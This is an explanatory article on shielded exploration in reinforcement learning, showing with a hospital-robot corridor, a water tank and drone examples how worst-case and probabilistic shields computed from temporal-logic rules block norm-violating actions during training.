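# Shielded exploration in reinforcement learning: how safety filters keep random actions from breaking social norms

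## Why can random exploration break a social norm?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher scores. Engineers have applied the method to board games, robots, self-driving cars and the training of language models. The program picks some of its actions at random, and these may include actions that people forbid. Shielded exploration is one way to address this problem. A filter, called a shield, stops forbidden actions before they take effect, both during training and afterwards. Most research on shields concerns physical dangers such as collisions, but a smaller body of work is about whether the same filters can hold a program to social, ethical and legal rules.

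### The learning loop

Researchers call the learning program the agent. At each step, the agent reads the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a reward (a single number) along with the next state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier events. If all the probabilities and rewards of a small MDP are known, a designer can calculate the best policy before the agent acts. Usually they aren't known, so the agent has to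 find out by acting.

Many agents do this by keeping a rating for every pair of state and action, the Q-value. Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, the ratings typically start at zero, and after every step the agent corrects one of them:

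Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in the new state s′. The bracket is the gap between what the step has just revealed and what the agent had expected. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the agent closes at once. The correction touches only the rating of the action that the agent has actually taken, and every other rating in the table stays where it was. (Where there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the ratings, and a lesson from one state can then spill over to similar ones. Somebody still has to pay for the first lesson.)

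### Why the agent acts at random

A reinforcement learning agent has to take some actions that do not currently look best, in order to learn what they lead to. This is called exploration. For example, a hypothetical hospital robot that delivers medicines might happen to reach the pharmacy by the long corridor on its first run and earn a positive reward. If it then always took the highest-rated action, it would never try the service lift, whose rating is still zero, even if the lift were twice as fast. Exploration reduces reward in the short run, so textbooks describe a trade-off between exploring and exploiting what the agent already knows.

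The simplest scheme is ε-greedy. The agent takes the action it rates highest with probability 1 − ε and draws one at random with probability ε, the exploration rate. The draw usually includes every available action, so each of the |A| actions has a probability of at least ε/|A| at every step, however badly the agent rates it. A common value is ε = 0.1, the default in the sample code of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Designers often reduce ε towards zero during training.

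Boltzmann exploration takes the ratings into account. The agent picks action a in state s with probability

exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/T)

where the sum runs over all actions a′ and T is a positive number, the temperature. A high temperature makes the choice nearly uniform, and a temperature close to zero makes it nearly greedy. Murphy sets the two schemes side by side for a choice between two actions, with ε = 0.1 and a temperature of 1. When the estimates are 4 and 6, ε-greedy picks the worse action 5% of the time and Boltzmann 12%. When they are 1 and 9, ε-greedy still picks the worse one 5% of the time, while for Boltzmann the figure rounds to zero. Here too the designer can turn exploration down over time. In the version that *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) analyses, the temperature falls in inverse proportion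 to the logarithm of the number of steps, so exploration fades slowly and never quite stops.

### A robot at the treatment-room door

The hospital robot often comes to a halt beside the door of a treatment room. It has three actions there: it can drive on, wait, or enter the room. Suppose that in the course of training it stands at this spot 3,000 times while a doctor and a patient are in consultation behind the door, and that it explores with ε = 0.1. It then acts at random on about 300 of those occasions, and one random pick in three is the door:

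0.1 × 1/3 × 3,000 = 100

Over the 3,000 visits, random picks alone are expected to interrupt 100 consultations. The count in any one training run will typically be within about ten of that. From the 21st visit on, the robot is more likely than not to have interrupted at least one consultation. Any times the robot enters because it rates the room highly, for example as a short cut, add to the total. Lowering ε evenly from 0.1 to zero over the same visits halves the expected number of random interruptions to 50.

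A penalty can discourage the robot from entering again, but without other information the robot learns of the penalty only by incurring it, because the update changes only the rating of the action taken. For example, the designer could subtract 10 from the reward whenever the robot enters during a consultation. If all three ratings start at zero, α is 0.1, and no action leads to any other reward, the first entry lowers the door's rating from 0 to −1 and the second lowers it to −1.9. Further entries push it towards −10. After the first entry, the door is no longer among the robot's highest-rated actions.

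The penalty doesn't reduce the number of random entries either. An ε-greedy agent makes its random picks without using its ratings, so the expected number stays at 100 whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000. Boltzmann exploration does respond to the penalty, but it starts out worse. While the three ratings are still equal, the robot enters on average on one visit in three, compared with one random entry in thirty visits under ε-greedy. At a temperature of 1 and with the same simplifications, it makes its first three entries within about two dozen visits on average, and about ten over all 3,000. Some more refined methods encourage the robot to enter. An exploration bonus, for instance, gives an extra reward for actions the agent has seldom tried in a given state, such as going through a door it has so far left alone.

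Simulations confirm the arithmetic. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, describes an agent that steers a delivery drone through a grid while a second drone tries to ram it. The agent lost reward for every safety violation. Without a shield, it eventually learned to avoid the other drone, but it committed violations while learning. The overview adds that penalties do not guarantee safety, even after an agent stops exploring and takes the actions it has learned are best.

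Designers can sometimes give an agent information about risks before it explores a new environment. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) first let an agent explore a practice grid where collisions with a moving obstacle do no harm. They used those collisions to train a classifier that recognises risky states in new grids. When it detects one, the agent switches from random exploration to a cautious policy fixed beforehand. The early violations still occur, but in the practice grid, and the method assumes that this grid behaves like the real environment.

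Leaving the norm out of the reward and expecting the agent to learn it anyway looks even less promising. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), two agents learned the same game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One received only the task reward. The other received extra reward for behaviour that was predictable, in line with the other side's values, and suited to which side had the advantage. The agent with only the task reward performed clearly worse and did not develop the other's coordinated behaviour. The result comes from a single game, and the extra reward gave the second agent a good deal of information about what its designers wanted. Still, it fits the update rule, because a norm that never affects the reward has no direct effect on the ratings.

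### A norm is more than a safety rule

The robot at the door broke a norm, even though it hurt nobody and damaged nothing. A norm is a social, ethical or legal rule that requires, forbids or permits something under stated conditions. A violation is a moment when the agent breaks a norm or safety rule that is in force.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives waiting one's turn in a queue as an example of a social norm. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the duty to help an injured person as an example of an ethical norm and the duty to stop at a red light as an example of a legal one. Social norms in the narrower sense are seldom written down, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Social Norms* (2011) treats them as the informal rules of groups and societies. One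 such rule is how close one may stand to somebody in conversation (Setman and Kelly, 2020). People notice at once when a stranger breaks it, even though this causes no measurable damage.

Whether an action violates a norm can depend on facts that leave the physical movement unchanged, whereas a collision is much the same event whenever it happens and whoever is present. Alcaraz gives the example of someone who takes an item from a shop without paying, which counts as stealing unless that person is the shop's manager. Similarly, the robot's movement through the door is harmless when the room is empty but an intrusion when a patient is undressing inside. It becomes acceptable again, even a duty, when the doctor has called for an urgent drug. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat such permissions as exceptions that suspend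 an obligation under certain conditions, and point out that some obligations arise only because someone has violated another. For example, a robot that has burst into a consultation should at least leave quickly.

Social norms overlap with physical safety, since many norms exist to prevent injuries. Stopping at a red light, for example, prevents crashes. But a driver who runs the light at an empty crossing at night still breaks the norm, and a system that detects only crashes would miss the violation.

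All this makes learning by trial and error harder than it is for collisions. A bumper switch can detect a crash, but a designer has to decide what counts as an intrusion and arrange a way to detect it. The state must also include the condition that the norm depends on. Suppose a consultation is going on half the time, the robot cannot tell when, and a delivery inside the room earns 8 points. With a 10-point penalty for intruding, the single rating for "enter" settles near 3, which is 8 minus half the penalty. Waiting earns 0, so the robot enters every time, even during consultations. If the penalty is raised to 20, the average falls to −2, and the robot stays out of the room even when it is empty and the nurse is waiting for the medicine. No size of penalty produces the behaviour the norm requires, because the table holds only one rating for both situations.

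### Three ways to make learning safer

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* sorts the methods of safe reinforcement learning into three families. One changes the reward, as the penalty at the door does. Its weakness for the early stages of training is plain from the example, and there is a practical difficulty besides: Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni argue that in a large environment with many interacting norms, nobody can feasibly list every forbidden event and put a price on each. (Later methods attach penalties to formally stated norms instead, which eases that difficulty.)

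Another family of methods leaves the reward unchanged and sets a separate limit on violations. The robot would then look for the fastest delivery policy that intrudes on fewer than, say, one in a thousand visits. The designer doesn't have to weigh a patient's privacy against a minute of delivery time on a single scale. But such a limit normally applies to an average, so it tolerates individual violations, and an agent that starts without knowledge must again commit intrusions to estimate how often its policies cause them.

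The third family blocks actions. A shield is a safety filter, computed from a rule and a model of the surroundings, that lets the agent carry out only the actions it classes as acceptable. It works during training as well as in later use, so it also filters randomly chosen actions. At the treatment-room door, a shield that has the rule and can tell when a consultation is going on would remove "enter" from the robot's options and leave it to explore between driving on and waiting. The expected number of intrusions from random actions would drop from 100 to zero, without the robot having to learn from a bad experience first. This requires someone to write down the rule and its exceptions, and an accurate model of the situation at the door.

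## How does a shield work out which actions to forbid?

Before training begins, a designer computes a shield, which lists the allowed actions for every situation in the model of the surroundings. The calculation below gives absolute guarantees because it allows an action only if no later turn of events, however unlikely, could force a violation. Shields that tolerate a small risk use probabilities instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) sets out this method for learning agents. One can work through its core algorithm by hand for a small example.

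### Writing the rule down

A shield of this kind enforces safety properties, which are requirements that something bad never happens. More exactly, a requirement is a safety property if every sequence of events that breaks it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. "Never be in the treatment room during a consultation" is a safety property because nothing the robot does afterwards can undo the intrusion. Rules about order and timing can also be safety properties, such as "once the valve is open, keep it open for at least three seconds" or "answer every request within five time units".

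Designers usually write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds time operators to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic. X p means that p holds at the next step, F p that it holds now or at some later step ("eventually"), and G p that it holds now and at every later step ("always"). The rule for the treatment room becomes G ¬(inside ∧ consultation). Operators can also be nested. "knock → X wait" means that if the robot knocks now, it waits at the next step, and G(knock → X wait) applies this to every knock.

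Standard algorithms check whether an LTL formula expresses a safety property and translate it into a safety automaton, a machine that reads events one by one and moves between a finite number of states, some of which count as safe. A sequence of events satisfies the formula if the automaton visits only safe states.

The automaton's states serve as its memory. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have a green light together, and both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A table of permitted outputs can enforce these two rules, since each concerns a single moment. Under a third rule, both lights must be red for a moment before the green light switches from one road to the other. Checking this requires a record of what the lights showed one step earlier,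 so the automaton has a state for "highway green", one for "farm road green", one for "both red", and an error state. A green light for the farm road is allowed after "both red" but is an error after "highway green".

### Modelling the surroundings as an opponent

The rule alone does not show when a violation has become unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. A filter that steps in at the edge is too late, and how much earlier it must step in depends on how the car moves. So the designer also needs an abstraction, a simplified model that keeps only the features that matter to the rule. For a drone that must not crash into buildings, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists the temperature and the drone's destination among the features a designer can leave out.

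An abstraction of the agent's surroundings lists what can happen after each action, without probabilities. It has to be conservative, meaning that it must include everything the real surroundings can do. If it omits a real possibility, the shield may allow a violation. Including possibilities that never occur in practice takes away some of the agent's freedom, but the rule is still safe.

The next step combines the rule's automaton with the abstraction into one larger model, their product. Each state of the product pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the surroundings. Computer scientists then treat the product as a two-player game. The agent chooses actions, and an imaginary opponent chooses among the outcomes that the abstraction permits. The agent wins if it never reaches a state in which the rule is broken. Including an opponent covers every case, because an agent that can win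 against the worst possible sequence of outcomes can also cope with any other.

To find out where the agent can win, the algorithm works backwards from the violations:

1. Put every state that breaks the rule into a set of dangerous states.
2. Add every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome inside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing new.

The last set is a fixpoint, since another round would leave it unchanged. The states outside it form the winning region, from which the agent can obey the rule whatever the environment does. In each of these states, the shield allows exactly the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the winning region. There is always at least one such action, because otherwise step 2 would have added the state to the dangerous set.

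### A corridor with five cells

Suppose the hospital robot is in a corridor of five cells, and cell 5 is a doorway it must never enter. It can go forward, wait or go back. Going forward moves it one cell, or two if the floor is slippery. Cell 4 is a ramp, where any action may end in cell 5. The rule, G ¬(cell 5), requires no memory of earlier steps, so the product has one state for each cell.

| Cell | Forward may lead to | Wait may lead to | Back may lead to | The shield allows |
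|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 (end of the corridor) | forward, wait, back |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 2 | 1 | wait, back |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 3 | 2 | wait, back |
| 4 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 3 or 5 | nothing (dangerous) |
| 5 | – | – | – | nothing (violation) |

The dangerous set starts as {5}. In the first round, the algorithm adds cell 4, because every action there may end in cell 5. It leaves out cells 1, 2 and 3, where the robot can wait safely. The set is now {4, 5}. In the second round, going forward from cell 2 or cell 3 may lead into the set, but waiting is still safe in both, so the algorithm adds no cells and stops. The winning region is {1, 2, 3}.

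From cell 1, going forward leads to cell 2 or 3, both in the winning region, so the shield allows it. From cell 3, going forward may take the robot into the doorway, so the shield forbids it. The shield must also forbid going forward from cell 2, because if the floor is slippery, the robot ends up on the ramp in cell 4, where avoiding the doorway depends on luck. A filter that looked only one step ahead would allow this move, since no single action takes the robot from cell 2 to the doorway. If cell 4 were ordinary floor on which the robot could safely wait, the dangerous set would be {5} alone, and the shield would allow going forward from cell 2.

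Which actions the shield forbids also depends on what the robot can observe. Suppose a sensor shows whether the floor is dry before each move. If the designer includes its reading in the abstraction, the shield will allow forward in cell 2 whenever the floor is dry, because the robot is certain to stop in cell 3. It will still forbid forward in cell 3, because that move leads to the ramp even when the floor is dry.

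A rule with a condition can turn into a blanket ban in the same way. Suppose the robot must stay out of the doorway only during consultations, but in the abstraction a consultation may begin at any step without warning. The shield then allows the same actions as before, because a consultation might start just as the robot reaches the doorway. To let the robot into the doorway while the room is free, the designer would have to model a warning, such as a lit sign, that always comes early enough for the robot to get clear.

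### A water tank with a slow valve

In the corridor, anyone can see which actions to forbid without an algorithm. The limits are less obvious in an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, where an agent controls the valve of a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, which the agent can't control. The agent must learn to keep the heater's energy use low without being told how it depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

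In LTL, the rule has four parts joined by "and":

| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(level > 0) | The tank never runs dry. |
| G(level < 100) | The tank never overflows. |
| G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close) | After it closes, the valve stays closed for two more seconds. |
| G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open) | After it opens, the valve stays open for two more seconds. |

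The automaton for this formula tracks how long the valve has been in its current setting, and the abstraction tracks how the level can change. Their product has 602 states, counting all violations as one state and all observations that contradict the abstraction as another. Most of the states are winning. The algorithm finds the others and disables the actions that lead to them, even when those actions might not cause a violation. In one state, for example, the shield disables "close" because the tank could then run dry, although the level might also hold steady.

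The finished shield does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 2 litres flow in per second and possibly nothing flows out:

93 + 3 × 2 = 99

Once the valve opens, it stays locked open for three seconds, and the level can rise by up to two litres each second. Opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 99, which is allowed, but opening it at 94 could bring the level to 100 and break the rule. A filter that checked only the next second would let the valve open at 97 litres, because the level could reach only 99 in that time. The level could then reach 101 a second later, with the valve still locked open.

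When the water runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, in which up to 3 litres may drain away. If the agent closes it at 4 litres, at least 1 litre is left, but at 3 litres the tank could run dry. Once the valve is open again, the level cannot fall further, because at least as much water flows in as flows out.

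The designer wrote down what must never happen and how fast water can flow. From these, the algorithm calculated both limits in less than a second, though neither 93 nor 4 appears in the formula. It didn't need the heater's energy curve, which doesn't affect the rule.

### What the proofs guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and never leave the agent without an allowed action. Correctness means that the sequence of events satisfies the rule whatever the agent chooses, as long as the surroundings behave in ways the abstraction allows. Both properties follow from how the algorithm builds the winning region. The agent starts inside the region, every state there has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action keeps the agent inside it. By induction, the agent never leaves the region, and no state in it breaks the rule. The proof does not depend on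 rewards or ratings, so it holds even for an agent that acts entirely at random. It also holds both for shields that give the agent a list of allowed actions in advance and for those that replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it.

The other property is minimal interference, meaning that the shield forbids nothing it could safely have allowed. More precisely, whenever the shield removes an action, there is some version of the surroundings, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which taking that action would create a positive probability of a violation no matter what the agent did next. The proof constructs such a version by giving a positive probability to every outcome the abstraction permits. The shield removes an action only if the imaginary opponent could force a violation after it. Because the rule is a safety property, that violation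 would occur within finitely many steps, and a finite run of outcomes that each have a positive probability has a positive probability itself.

In the corridor, one such version has a floor that is slippery half the time and a ramp on which every action ends in the doorway at least half the time. Going forward from cell 2 would then have at least a one in four chance of leading to a violation within two steps. The real floor may be dry all year, in which case the shield would block a harmless move every day. It would still interfere as little as possible in the sense of the theorem, because the abstraction does not include this information about the floor.

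A shield's correctness also depends on the abstraction. The shield only has to work in surroundings that fit this model, so the method counts it as a win for the agent when the surroundings do something the model rules out. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* stresses that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model of the world. Sometimes no shield exists. If the robot starts on the ramp, it is already outside the winning region, and the designer has to change the corridor or settle for a weaker rule.

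The backward search is fast for the size of the model, taking time proportional to the number of states and transitions, but models grow quickly. One robot in the corridor has five possible positions, but a robot and ten people who move independently have 5¹¹ joint positions, or about 49 million. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more. Designers therefore try hard to leave irrelevant features out of the abstraction.

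### Where shields came from

In the 1980s, before machine learning used filters that disable actions, control engineers developed the idea for factories and communication networks, where events happen one at a time and only some can be controlled. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham studied when a "supervisor" can keep such a system within a set of legal sequences of events. They reduced the question to finding the largest controllable part of the legal set.

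*The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a 1989 survey, describes a supervisor that can disable controllable events, such as the start of a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown. A set of event sequences is controllable if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. Such a set is similar to a winning region, and the survey also computes it by repeating a calculation until nothing changes. It calls the result "minimally restrictive" because the supervisor disables no more than it must.

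The survey's best example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door lets only one of the animals through, in one direction, and the supervisor can close any of the doors except one. It must give the animals as much freedom as possible while ensuring that they are never in the same room and that both can always return to where they started. The solution is to wait until one animal leaves its room and then shut the other one in. If the cat leaves first, it can roam all the remaining rooms, but if the mouse does, it can enter only the rooms from which it can get back.

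The term "shield" comes from runtime enforcement, a separate field concerned with correcting programs and devices while they run. Bloem and colleagues wanted to protect hardware designs that are too complex to verify in full. Earlier enforcement methods halted a program at its first violation, inserted or suppressed actions, or delayed actions until they had proved harmless. These methods don't suit a traffic light, which must always show a signal. Bloem and colleagues proposed a shield that sits behind the device and corrects a wrong output immediately, changing as little as possible. They built it from the required properties alone, without examining the device's design. For the crossing of the highway and the farm road, their tool produced a shield in a fraction of a second.

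Unlike a learning agent's errors, hardware errors are supposed to be rare. Bloem and colleagues allow their shield to depart from the device's output for at most k steps after a violation. If a second violation occurs during this recovery period, the shield switches to a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the rule but no longer keeps its corrections to a minimum. An exploring agent would soon trigger this mode because it routinely proposes forbidden actions. Alshiekh and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the hardware version, dropped the recovery period and added the abstraction of the surroundings.

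Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018) presents a similar design. It describes the physics with differential equations and uses a theorem prover to show that a controller is safe, instead of solving a game on a finite model. In the main example, one car follows another and must not hit it. The verified controller always allows the car behind to widen the gap, but allows it to close the gap or hold it steady only under stated conditions. A monitor derived from the proof restricts the learning agent to these permitted actions. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe while it learns, provided that the equations describe the real motion accurately. A second monitor checks whether they do as the car drives.

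Both approaches rely on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and remains true after every round. A proof about a controller that runs in a loop needs one, and a winning region is the largest one that keeps the rule. A theorem prover can work with any invariant that keeps the rule, so its filter may forbid more than necessary. But it can handle positions and speeds that vary continuously, which a list of cells can only roughly approximate.

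### Why "eventually" is harder

This works because any violation of a safety property happens at a definite moment, from which the algorithm can work backwards. Liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually, have no such moment. Suppose the robot must eventually deliver a parcel to a cabinet in cell 3, written F(cell 3). If it has waited in cell 1 for a whole day, it has not yet broken the rule, because it could still set off tomorrow. No finite sequence of events proves a violation, so the shield cannot forbid any single action as the one that breaks the rule.

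*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a partial solution. The shield can forbid actions that would make success impossible, for example by keeping a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination. The agent still has to get the drone there. If it keeps exploring with ε-greedy, it will eventually try every action that the shield permits. But if a designer turns exploration off, a trained agent that has learned to stay put may do so indefinitely. Preventing this requires the shield to force the agent to act, and it is unclear when it should, because the agent might have done what was required on its own a little later. One proposal is to assign penalties to both violations and interventions, and to look for the best balance.

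In the corridor, the robot cannot guarantee both avoiding the doorway and reaching the cabinet against a worst-case opponent. The shield forbids going forward from cell 2, so the robot can reach cell 3 only by slipping there from cell 1. If the floor stays dry forever, it never arrives. If the floor is slippery every now and then, it will get there with probability 1, provided it keeps going back to cell 1 to try again. The abstraction cannot express this because it contains no probabilities.

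Adding a deadline turns an "eventually" requirement into a safety property. "Deliver the parcel within 30 minutes" fails at a definite moment, and the automaton needs only a clock to detect it. But the designer has to justify the deadline, and the agent must be able to meet it even in the worst case, which this robot could not do however long the deadline was. Many social norms forbid something, such as entering a room or jumping a queue, but others require something, such as helping an injured person. A shield cannot detect that help is late unless someone specifies how soon it must come.

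## What does a shield do when harm is only probable?

Suppose the hospital robot's brakes fail at one step in 10,000, and without brakes it rolls through the doorway in cell 5 from anywhere in the corridor. If the designer adds this failure to the abstraction, the worst-case shield blocks every action, because the imaginary opponent can choose a brake failure at any step. Every cell is then dangerous, and the winning region is empty. If the designer leaves the failure out, the shield allows actions again, but its guarantee depends on the brakes never failing. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same dilemma for sensors and actuators, which fail rarely but sometimes with catastrophic results. A probabilistic shield can avoid this dilemma because it accounts for how likely each outcome is.

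### The lowest achievable risk

To build one, the designer attaches a probability to each outcome in the abstraction, which turns it into an MDP, and chooses a horizon h and a risk threshold τ. The shield allows an action if the probability of a violation within h steps is at most τ when the agent takes that action first and the safest available action at every later step. The winning region now consists of the states with at least one allowed action.

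A dynamic program, which solves short horizons first and builds longer ones from them, computes these probabilities. Let m(s, h) be the lowest achievable risk from state s within h steps, and m(s, a, h) the same risk if the agent begins with action a. If s already breaks the rule, m(s, h) is 1 for every h. For all other states:

m(s, 0) = 0

m(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′, h − 1)

m(s, h) = the smallest m(s, a, h) over all actions a

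The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The running time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

The horizon must be finite in many applications because even a very rare accident becomes certain given enough time. The robot's brakes have a 0.2% chance of failing within 20 steps and about a 10% chance within 1,000. Without a step limit, every action would have a risk of 1, and the probabilistic shield would be as useless as the worst-case one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting h to the length of the mission, the expected life of the battery, or the time a safety procedure takes.

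### The corridor with probabilities

This version of the example ignores the brakes. A forward move slides the robot two cells instead of one with probability 0.1. The ramp in cell 4 carries the robot into cell 5 with probability 0.2 per step, even if it waits or tries to go back. Going forward from the ramp always ends in cell 5.

The robot can stay in cell 3 without any risk, so its lowest achievable risk there is 0. On the ramp, the safest action is to go back, with a risk of 0.2. From these two values, the program works out the risk of going forward from cells 2 and 3:

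From cell 2: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

From cell 3: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28

| Cell | Risk of forward | Risk of wait | Risk of back | Allowed at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | forward, wait, back |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | forward, wait, back |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | wait, back |
| 4 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.20 | nothing |

These figures hold for every horizon of two steps or more. With a one-step horizon, the program would calculate the risk of going forward from cell 2 as zero, so even a shield with τ = 0.01 would allow that move.

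With τ = 0.05, the robot can drive from cell 2 to the cabinet in cell 3 and deliver its parcel, with a 2% risk of ending up in the doorway. The worst-case shield prevented this move. However, the robot can now also leave the winning region, which the worst-case shield never allowed. One forward move in ten from cell 2 ends on the ramp, where no action meets the threshold.

The designer therefore has to add a fallback for states without an allowed action. This can be a fixed manoeuvre, such as braking or landing, or a rule that the agent must take the safest action available, which on the ramp is going back.

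Some shields avoid the need for a fallback by comparing each action with the safest one in the same state. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has at least one action it can take. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which traces this method to Jansen and colleagues, gives an example with a factor of 1/2. If the safest action has a 10% risk of harm, the shield accepts any action with a risk of up to 20%.

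In the corridor, however, a relative threshold makes the shield strict where the robot is fairly safe and lenient where it is in danger. Some action in cell 2 has no risk, and twice zero is zero, so the shield forbids moving to the cabinet, which has a 2% risk. On the ramp, the lowest risk is 20%, so the shield accepts anything up to 40% and lets the robot wait there at a risk of 36%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, found the same strictness in all their test environments. Each had a policy without any risk, so a relative shield allowed no risky choice, whatever the factor.

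### A drone in the wind

Experiments can help determine how much risk a shield should allow. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports one in which agents learned to fly a delivery drone across a grid without hitting a building. In each cell, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone in a direction specific to that cell. One agent learned without a shield, and the others learned with shields that had a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

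The lower the threshold, the fewer violations occurred during training. But the agents allowed a small risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of 0.

The routes the agents learned help explain this. The unshielded agent took the shortest and narrowest path, which had a relatively high risk of a crash. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way round them, which lowered its final reward. A small tolerance removed the worst routes and left most of the useful ones. The result comes from one grid with one wind pattern, so the same thresholds may not suit other tasks.

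### A small risk taken many times

The thresholds in the drone experiment limited the risk of each action, not of a whole flight. In the corridor, this makes a large difference. Suppose the robot shuttles between cell 2 and the cabinet and makes the forward move 100 times. The shield allows it every time, because 0.02 is below 0.05. The probability that the robot ends up in the doorway at least once is

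1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

By the 35th trip, a violation is more likely than not. The shield works correctly throughout, because each calculation starts from the current state and leaves out the risks the robot has already taken.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a small example to compare three ways of handling probable harm. An agent repeatedly chooses between a harmless action A and a risky action B. The probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 0.1, and any policy that takes B at most once meets this limit. After the agent's first move, the designer must decide whether the shield should now allow B.

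A lenient shield allows B because the agent can still meet the requirement by taking A from then on. The same reasoning applies at the next step, so the agent can take B every time and break the limit. If each B carried a 10% risk, taking B four times would carry a total risk of about 34%.

A shield with memory allows B only if the agent did not take it on the first move. This keeps the total within the limit, but it restricts the agent because of an earlier risk that caused no harm. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls such policies conservative and hard to compute.

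A strict shield never allows B. That works in this example, but in general a strict shield can block every action in a state even though safe policies exist.

The article uses the lenient design, which allows an action as long as the agent can still keep the rule afterwards. This design is the closest to the worst-case shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also leaves out past risk to keep the calculation manageable, and accepts that the agent may reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds.

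Whether that is acceptable depends on whose risk the designer wants to limit. Once a robot has made a dangerous move without incident, the danger is over, and it seems arbitrary to treat that robot differently from one that has waited all morning. But the patients behind the door care about how often the robot bursts in over a day. A limit per action is of little use to them unless they also know how many risky actions the robot takes.

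### Limiting the risk of a whole run

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) makes the shield with a memory more practical. It adds a number, the safety level, to the agent's state. This is the highest probability of a violation that the agent is allowed from that point on, and it starts at p, the limit for the whole run. Whenever the agent acts, it also sets a new level for each state it might reach next. The average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of those states, cannot exceed the current level. No state can receive a level below its lowest achievable risk.

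Suppose the robot starts in cell 2 with p = 0.05. If it goes forward, it lands with probability 0.1 on the ramp, which needs a level of at least 0.2, so the move uses 0.02 of the budget. The remaining 0.03 goes to cell 3, which the robot reaches with probability 0.9, so its level there is 0.03/0.9, or about 0.033. If it returns to cell 2 and goes forward again, its level falls to (0.033 − 0.02)/0.9, or about 0.015. A third trip would need 0.02, so the shield forbids it, although the agent could still choose that trip with a probability low enough to fit the remaining budget, since the method allows randomised choices. A direct calculation agrees, giving a total risk of about 4% for two trips and nearly 6% for three, against a budget of 5%.

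Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses its actions from the state and the safety level keeps the total risk at or below p. They also prove that if the lowest achievable risks are known exactly, the best policy behind the shield earns as much reward as the best policy that respects the limit. They tested the method on several grid worlds, a media-streaming task and a version of Pac-Man, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded agents stayed within their limits throughout training. They usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded agents, and much more slowly where the direct route to the goal ran too close to a field of lava.

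A limit on a whole run still applies to each run separately, and training usually consists of many runs, or episodes. With p = 0.05, 1,000 training episodes may contain 50 violations on average. A designer who wants fewer than one violation on average across all 1,000 episodes would need a limit below 0.001 per episode.

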